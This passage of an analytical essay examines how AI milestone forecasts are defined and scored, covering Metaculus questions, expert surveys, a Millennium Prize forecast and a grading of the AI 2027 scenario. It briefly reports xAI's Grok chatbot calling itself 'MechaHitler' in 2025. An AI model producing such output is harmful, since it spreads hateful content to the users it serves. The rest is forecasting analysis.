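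Only two of Newman's milestones seemed to him to meet all the requirements: acing the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house. The Putnam is a strange choice by his own standards, because it is an artificial test with little economic importance. Its main advantage is that everyone can agree on the score.

### A question with four parts

Another way to avoid relying on one flawed test is to combine several. Since January 2020, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has asked forecasters to predict when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

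- pass a Turing test hard enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest in which judges try to tell programs from people;
- answer Winograd schemas, questions in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- beat three quarters of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
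- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that forecasters expected human-like AI in January 2026, though about a year earlier they had expected it in October 2042. The forecasting question was still unresolved when January 2026 ended. The following month, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met every part of the question's criteria except the Atari game.

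Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single system to meet every requirement, so successes by three different models don't meet even those three. A newer model could probably manage all three, but someone would have to demonstrate it. The question also requires the system to play a video game from 1984, and few companies have much reason to test their latest model on that.

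People also disagree about which part is the hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was, because it is the only part in which somebody is actively trying to make the AI fail. A judge can sometimes unmask a commercial chatbot by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse, which has little to do with how generally capable it is. The contest itself may not help decide whether an AI has passed. Metaculus' question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". The limit on SAT exams in the training data is also hard to check, because developers rarely publish everything they train on.

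The question requires all four parts, so a single test that nobody has run can delay the result. A forecaster then has to predict whether someone will bother to run it, which has little to do with when AI will transform society.

Metaculus (2023) accepts either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. A general announcement like Brockman's, which doesn't mention the four tests, shouldn't be enough. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. This guarantees a verdict but lets one person choose who decides. The official date is when the developers first publicly described the system and its abilities, so a later ruling could find that the milestone had already been reached while people were still forecasting it.

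The question was still open in Metaculus's latest 2026 listing. About 1,800 people had made forecasts, with a median of 3 September 2027 and the middle half of the distribution running from September 2026 to November 2029. Earlier in the year, the median had been June 2028. Although AI improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, the expected date moved later by more than a year and a half, probably at least partly because forecasters learned how hard the question is to resolve.

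Judges could instead give partial credit, but then the record depends on how they count it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), examines the annual *State of AI Report*, which grades its own predictions from the year before. Of ten predictions, it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Its success rate is 20% if only the correct predictions count and 70% if the partly correct ones do too. The report sensibly grades each prediction on all its conditions, not only the easiest. But its latest list ends with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define it, so that prediction has no conditions to grade.

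### Choosing a threshold

Defining a milestone by a single number avoids the problem of missing parts, but people need to know what value to look for, and with time horizons they don't. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to forecast the Automated Coder. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to that milestone, or whether any finite one would.

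*I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a reason why a modest horizon might be enough. A software project that takes many months may be a collection of tasks that each take a few weeks, much as a 100-question school test is 100 very short tasks. If so, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size, with some AIs managing and dividing up the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, partly because large projects benefit from someone who understands the whole.

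The date depends heavily on the threshold chosen for the Automated Coder. Suppose the best AI has a horizon of 16 hours and horizons double every four months. AI would reach a threshold of 80 hours in about nine months and a threshold of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in about 28 months. If no finite horizon is enough, horizons can't be used to date the milestone. Even if METR's measurements were perfectly accurate, people would still disagree about whether the milestone had been reached.

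Lifland and colleagues therefore prefer to use coding uplift. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no speed-up. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Getting there takes

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. Their full model puts the threshold at 32, but that adds only about four months. Uplift is harder to measure than a test score, however. If the average of 4 from Anthropic's staff survey is right, the wait falls from 21 months to 13. So with uplift there is less doubt about the target and more about the starting point.

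The Automated Coder's definition also refers to a choice between a company's software engineers and its coding AI, which no company is likely to face. A judge would have to ask managers what they would do, or infer it from something measurable such as uplift. Lifland and colleagues also tried basing their forecast on AI companies' revenue, and found that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates. This makes the forecast somewhat more credible, but a judge would still have to decide which of the three measures to use.

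Ordinary benchmarks have clearer scores, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Some of the questions also leak into the data used to train new models, which raises scores without making the models more capable. A milestone based on one of today's benchmarks may therefore be useful for 2027 but almost useless for 2035. Sarma and colleagues recommend adding new questions to tests every month or keeping the questions secret.

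Even on a new test with secret questions, whether an AI has reached a milestone can depend on the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with the standard setup, in which the model can keep notes as it plays. With a setup that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, the model scored 99.9%, at lower cost. A forecast that "an AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" had come true with the second setup but, as of that report, not with the first. Both are reasonable ways to test a model, so the resolution criteria have to specify which one counts.

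The same day, the scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, raised a further doubt, which amounts to Newman's worry about easier substitutes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected the model to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

### Rewriting the 2028 goal

OpenAI's second goal, a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, could become a proper milestone if someone wrote down now the rules for judging whether it has been met. The rules below are one possibility, and their numbers are judgement calls.

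| | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system at OpenAI can complete AI research projects, without human help, to a standard that the company would accept from its own researchers |
| Date | The system finishes the test by 31 March 2028, and the judges publish their verdict by 30 June |
| Test | The judges draw 30 projects at random from the company's research plans, each expected to take a skilled researcher one to three months. The system receives only the aim and a computing budget, and chooses the experiments itself |
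| Judges | OpenAI picks one, an outside evaluator picks another, and those two pick a third. The majority decides |
| Evidence | The judges see the finished work and complete records of every run, including failures, costs and all messages from people |
| Result | Yes if the judges accept 18 or more projects, no if they accept 11 or fewer |
| Unclear cases | After 12 to 17 acceptances, the system attempts 30 more projects, and the answer is yes if the judges accept at least 30 of the 60. A project counts as a failure if a person corrected or redirected the system, or if the records are incomplete |
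| No test | If OpenAI refuses access or has deliberately paused this work, the verdict is "not tested" |

The judges should draw the projects before anyone at OpenAI decides whether a person or an AI will do them. This prevents the company from picking tasks that suit its system and reduces self-pollution, because the list won't consist only of work that AI has already failed at. Research often produces negative results, so the judges should accept a project that shows an idea doesn't work if the experiments were sound.

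The test has a second round because 30 projects is a small sample. If the rule were "at least 15 out of 30", a system that could do only 40% of such projects would pass about 18% of the time by luck. It would score 18 or more only about 2% of the time. For scores in the middle range, the extra projects cost more but make luck less likely to decide the verdict.

The "not tested" verdict separates a decision to slow down from a technical failure. Forecasters who care only about whether the system exists by the date can treat the question as cancelled, while those who want to know when automated research will arrive should count the delay. They need to choose before the date, or they could pick whichever reading makes their forecast look better.

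These rules would be expensive and would require OpenAI to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets, so the company might well refuse. People could also still disagree about the word "researcher". Someone could insist that a real researcher has to decide which aims are worth pursuing, which this test leaves to people. That would also be a reasonable milestone, but it is a different one and would need its own probability.

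## How accurate forecasts of AI milestones have been

Enough forecasts of AI milestones have reached their target dates to give a rough record of accuracy, though most looked no more than a few years ahead. Forecasters have predicted test scores a year ahead fairly well, and AI's effects outside the tests less well. They have often underestimated progress in mathematics. These forecasts were separate from one another, whereas *AI 2027* lays out a connected path, which the AI Futures Project has graded itself.

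### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people answered. The respondents weren't typical even of people who work in AI. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

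| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
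| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though a little less impressive than they look. OpenAI's o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath shortly before the forecasts, so forecasters who knew this were predicting a rise to 40% from 24%, not from 2%. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher.

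The forecasters clearly underestimated progress on Cybench, where they expected scores to rise by 27 percentage points and the actual rise was 47. Some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid scrutiny by not publishing high hacking scores, so they were partly forecasting what companies would publish.

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI raised three of them: cybersecurity (the median forecast was 60%), the ability of models to act autonomously (65%), and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (30%). It dropped the fourth, persuasion, from its framework in April, so nobody could score that forecast. The average Brier score for the other three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge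 the forecasters' skill.

The forecasts were least accurate on revenue, which grew almost fivefold when many forecasters had expected it to double or triple. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion. Newman had observed that AI tends to beat expectations on artificial tests and disappoint on real tasks. Revenue is an exception to this pattern, while public concern fits it better, since it barely rose.

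Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. They had past scores for benchmarks, but nobody had a comparable series for how much a model helps a novice make a weapon.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the 2025 survey. In mid-January 2026 she published forecasts for the year, and by early March her forecast of AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks already looked too low. In August, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored ten forecasts about particular tasks, five months early. In each of five areas she had chosen one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance.

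| Area | About 80% likely | By 13 August | About 20% likely | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
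| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game that rivals a well-regarded text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count supports this only weakly. She gave five of the ten milestones an 80% chance of happening during the year and the other five a 20% chance, so the expected total was five. If those five were spread evenly, about three would have happened by mid-August, 62% of the way through the year. Two definitely had and one probably had, which is on schedule. If the mathematics paper also counts, AI was about 30% ahead.

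The forecast about writing a paper is hard to judge. Over the summer, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, and Cotra announced on X that AI had beaten this forecast. Several people replied that AIs couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. Her forecast did say "write a paper", but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and she decided that AI had beaten it in spirit. Producing correct mathematics was still quite different from writing a publishable paper. A few weeks later, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced new results on fluid equations, obtained with a colleague and several AI models. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, he described the first AI-written proof he received as "the most horrendous I have ever read".

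People whose views Cotra respects told her in January that the forecasts were probably a bit too bold. She still doesn't think the forecasts' early success should automatically raise her probability of an intelligence explosion. She picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she expects such tasks to be easier for AI too. Of the tasks, AI was furthest from managing the wedding, which requires months of dealing with caterers, photographers and guests.

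### A Millennium Prize problem

The best test so far of a longer-range forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the estimates that 277 panelists gave in August and September 2025 for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems.

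| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts | Median | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% or less | 10% | 20% or more |
| 2030 | 10% or less | 20% | 50% or more |
| 2040 | 30% or less | 60% | 81% or more |

On 8 September 2026, 51 weeks after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds. Another AI model then put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

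The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of doing this within fifteen years, and AI did it in one. The forecasting question is still open, though, because of its wording. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts the answer as yes if there are credible reports by the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Otherwise, the answer is no.

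Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, checked the Clay Institute's conditions for awarding its prize before forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The only prize awarded before the survey came more than seven years after publication. Mayland therefore put the probability at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030, and 80% for 2040.

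If the Clay Institute follows that timetable, the 2027 question will resolve as no, and experts who gave it 3% will get almost perfect scores even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. But an earlier statement by the institute could be enough for the question to resolve as yes, because the panel's rules require reports that somebody has found a solution and don't mention the prize.

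Many of the experts with low forecasts mentioned the two-year wait, so their figures for 2027 and 2030 partly reflect the rules rather than their view of AI. Their figures for 2040 are a better guide to that view, since two years matter much less over fifteen. If the 2040 question resolves as yes, a forecast of 81% will get a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% will get 0.49. Someone who spread 30% evenly over the fifteen years would have given the first year only about 2%.

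Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians might solve one of the problems within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's forecast more than anything else, and it proved a good guide to which problem would be solved and when, although another company solved it.

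Experts with low forecasts tended to think the problems needed deep new concepts that current kinds of AI couldn't supply. They were wrong about the outcome, but may have been partly right that new concepts were needed. Quanta Magazine explains that the strategy came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had already produced infinite speeds in related equations, but only by applying an outside force that was too irregular for the prize problem. OpenAI's agents found a way to do it with a smooth force. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, people had supplied much of the insight before the AI started, though the last step may well have needed some too.

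Others had expected a solution much earlier or much later. One AI commentator gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a median forecast of December 2035. That median comes from only 17 people, and their question is harder because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

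### Why some records look too slow and others too fast

Forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics before. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but a Google model reached 50% at the end of June 2022.

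In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The superforecasters did worse on AI, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that went on to happen, compared with 24.6% from the experts, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's results.

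These averages can mislead because they cover only the milestones that occurred. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 milestones and 20 of them occur. She is perfectly calibrated, but her average for the ones that occurred is 20%, so she seems to have badly underestimated progress. Someone who gave 90% to all 100 would average 90% on the same measure, despite being a much worse forecaster. The gap between the two groups in the tournament is still interesting, but showing that the experts were better at forecasting AI would also require the probabilities they gave to advances that didn't happen.

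By the start of 2022, AI had reached two of the milestones in a 2016 survey of AI researchers, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). It beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker in July 2019, about two years before the date by which the surveyed researchers thought this had a 50% chance of happening. It passed a human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, more than 13 years before their 50% date. Judged on those two milestones, their forecasts were much too late. But their answers across the full list implied that AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, twice as many as it did. The margin of error on that estimate runs from one to seven, so the results for the full list are compatible with good calibration.

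Well-known individuals, by contrast, have tended to predict too much progress. Every year jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, collects public predictions about AI and grades the old ones. Of the 11 about 2025, eight were too high. For example, someone predicted a score of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam, but the best model scored about 37%. Only one prediction was clearly too low, and it was jessicata's own. As jessicata points out, people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make striking predictions about the next year, so the list doesn't represent what informed people in general believed.

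Surveys that record everyone's answer before the event avoid both problems. Of the surveys covered here, the 2025 one is arguably the fairest test. Its respondents were accurate or slightly underestimated progress on most benchmarks, and they greatly underestimated revenue.

### Milestones that moved without the arrival date

If milestones are evidence about transformative AI, someone who starts to expect them sooner should usually expect transformative AI sooner too. Zhang and colleagues could look for this pattern by comparing answers from 2016 with those of nearly 300 machine-learning researchers they surveyed in late 2019 and early 2020.

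The researchers brought forward their forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys included. They now expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034 instead of 2059, and to do well in the Putnam mathematics competition 29 years earlier than they had forecast. But the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2058 to 2060.

Changes in the questions between 2016 and 2019 make the contrast sharper. In 2016 a milestone counted once a leading lab could have reached it within a year, while in 2019 somebody had to have actually reached it and made it public. Most of the milestone dates moved closer despite this harder standard. The definition of human-level AI, however, became easier to meet. In 2016 machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while in 2019 they only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks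 better than the typical person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues also re-surveyed 49 people from the first survey, using the original wording for human-level AI. The group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a group that small could have shifted that far by chance.

Many researchers seem to have answered the two kinds of question separately, which would fit the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a person's milestone dates and their date for human-level AI. This is weak evidence because each person forecast only three milestones, so the study could easily have missed a modest connection.

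The researchers could also have been consistent. AI reaches human level only when it can do the last of the necessary tasks, so faster progress on novels and mathematics needn't change the date if something else is holding it back. A person might think, say, that language models had brought bestsellers closer and done nothing for plumbing. (The researchers had become more optimistic about at least one physical task, assembling any LEGO set.)

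In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But Epoch AI notes that the two forecasts needn't be linked, and contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project with Ege Erdil, who expects full automation much later. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about when such machines will arrive. Two people who disagree about this could predict the same scores for the next year and learn nothing from the results about who is right.

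Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast arrival date 13 years earlier. For several years before that, their milestone forecasts had already implied faster progress. A shift in milestone forecasts could be an early sign that arrival forecasts are about to move, but one case is hardly enough to rely on.

### From short-range to long-range forecasts

Milestone forecasts would be more useful if people who did well on them could also be trusted to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. There is very little evidence either way. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

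Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and their advantage lasted for several years. Their low probabilities for AI advances in the 2022 tournament suggest that this skill carried over poorly to a fast-moving technology, even at a range of three years or less. Cotra did very well at forecasting AI in 2025, but her next forecast proved too slow on time horizons within two months.

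In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the year's questions as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. The year's results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either group's arrival date over the other's.

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast both near-term events and the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so one can also check whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about catastrophe. This would show what good short-range forecasters believe about the long run, but not whether they are right, since none of the long-range questions has resolved.

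The record of arrival forecasts is also lopsided. Until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts that can resolve are those that named too early a date, like the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database. Forecasts that named too late a date are still open. A tally of resolved forecasts would therefore make forecasters look too optimistic whether or not they were.

The expert panel should help, since its questions run to 2027, 2030 and 2040, but the broadest ones will be hard to score. The panel forecast what share of its own members would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected it after readers pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. The question closest to transformative AI was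 whether AI's impact by 2040 would at least match that of developments such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. The experts gave this a 32% chance on average. Murphy and colleagues told them in advance that nobody would ever resolve the question, because the answer is too subjective.

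## AI 2027: a detailed path checked against events

The fullest test so far of a published path to transformative AI began in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*. In this scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave dates for AI's progress from clumsy assistants to superintelligence in under three years. They wanted predictions concrete enough for people to judge years later who had been right, even though that meant describing only one of many possible futures.

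AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads AI development. In mid-2025 AI agents can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet but often bungle the job, while specialised coding agents begin to change programming. Late that year OpenBrain builds the world's biggest data centres and develops Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research. AI takes over more of the company's coding in 2026, and in March 2027 OpenBrain starts deploying superhuman coders, which can do any programming task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. These coders speed up research until AIs can run it themselves, and those AIs produce superintelligence before the end of the year. Because each step helps cause the next, a delay in an early step should push back the later ones.

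### The odds at publication

The authors didn't expect events to follow this schedule. In the LessWrong post introducing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote that they were highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". The blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the team's material into a story, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. That implies about a one-in-five chance that AI would progress at least that quickly.

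The chance of the whole path was much lower, since it also needs dozens of particular events to happen at particular times.

While the team was writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year and, as Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

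### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked the scenario's first nine months. It estimated a pace multiplier for each numerical prediction, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast as the scenario.

OpenAI's market value makes a simple example. When the scenario came out in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the story, companies reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so

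pace ≈ 2 months / 6 months ≈ 0.33

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. That is about a fifth of the predicted progress, though the exact figure depends on the starting date.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
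|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

METR's 80% time horizon for coding was harder to grade. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory in AI 2027's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the originally published graph, and that line contained an error. The authors reported both numbers, but someone using the original graph could fairly say that progress was a third slower than forecast.

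The overall estimate also depends on how the multipliers are averaged. Averaging first within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across them gave between 58% and 66%, which was summarised as roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Taken individually, the 15 predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. If those seven had been exactly on schedule, a mean of 75% would imply that the other eight averaged only about 53%. The authors preferred the category average because they were fairly sure how fast computing power would grow, but much less sure how capable the resulting AI would be. The category average also made their own scenario look less accurate, so they are unlikely to have chosen it to flatter themselves.

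In the scenario, the run from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 51, lasting from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters also expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, and adjusting for that gave them a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### Regrading in August 2026

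By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on what they included and how they averaged it. Kokotajlo's working figure was 75%. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace and in early 2028 at 60%, so the choice of averaging method moves the date by more than half a year.

Part of the rise from 65% to 75% could come from changes in the list of predictions. The August grading left out the old mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the badly missed SWE-bench score, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also split one estimate of how much AI speeds up software research into two, for public and internal models. These changes are defensible, since a check on current progress should use current predictions, but they mean that the rise alone isn't enough to conclude that progress accelerated.

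The speed-up of software research was far behind the other measures because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. By the end of that year, they thought, AI was helping about as much as AI 2027 had originally assumed it did at the start of the story. A pace multiplier describes this badly, because it took most of a year for the speed-up to reach the scenario's starting value.

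The AI 2027 team's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all on the survey they had chosen. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may well be right, but forecasters can explain away almost any miss if they change the measure afterward.

### The parts that aren't numbers

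The authors judged that most of the story's descriptions of 2025 held up. OpenAI released an agent in July 2025, with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it much. The authors concede that some of the descriptions were easy to get right. For instance, the passage about how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

Other predictions depended on interpretation. AI 2027 predicted that chatbots would no longer misbehave as strikingly as some had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote excluded cases in which users had deliberately provoked the AI, but users had only partly provoked Grok, so the authors left open whether the incident contradicted the prediction.

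Lifland and colleagues considered the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. They found the section on mid-2026 less accurate. In it, China recognizes the importance of AI, merges its leading projects and gives them priority for chips, but they saw no sign of this. They judged that the best Chinese models were about four months behind, perhaps somewhat more, which is close to the scenario's six.

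*AI 2027 Update* (2026) is a partly independent assessment by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the scenario's original timelines research. FutureSearch had been the most cautious contributor, with a median forecast of 2032 for superhuman coders. A year later, it found an "unnerving number of parallels" between the story and the news.

The closest match between the scenario and events involves hacking. In AI 2027, the training that teaches Agent-1 to code also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's testers likewise attributed this ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave the model to only about 40 organisations. Similarly, OpenBrain in the scenario keeps a powerful model to itself,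 but not until January 2027.

The political parallels are looser. In the story, the government and OpenBrain work closely together, and "AI safety sympathizers" lose their positions inside the company in May 2027. In reality, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February 2026 over limits that the company wouldn't drop, and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a decision that a judge later blocked. In both cases people treated concern about safety as disloyalty, but someone who read the scenario in 2025 would not have predicted that dispute from it.

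FutureSearch admitted that it couldn't measure how many of a story's details had come true. Someone who looks for resemblances afterwards will find some in any long story. The company also noticed China's absence and still thought superhuman coders were unlikely by March 2027. Despite the parallels, it moved its median by only one year, to 2031.

### Later, earlier, then much earlier

The AI 2027 team kept publishing new forecasts as it graded the old ones. After 2025, it used three main milestones, in order: the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and then Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

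| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

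The dates in the first five rows are medians. The January 2026 forecasts followed a new model from December 2025, but both men had already made most of the change to their forecasts by November. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland added two years in July 2025, after the team corrected its old model and a METR study found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He later added two more because of the new model's early results.

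Several newspapers reported the new dates as a retreat from 2027. The Guardian's headline was that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". These reports compared the year Kokotajlo had previously considered most likely with a new median, or with the output of a model using Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

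In April 2026 the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier, partly because time horizons were growing faster. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier, without any new measurement of how capable AI is.

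The August forecasts were slightly earlier again, with very wide intervals. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029.

On 10 November, AI 2027 moved its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher into 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. One new piece of evidence influenced this change more than any other.

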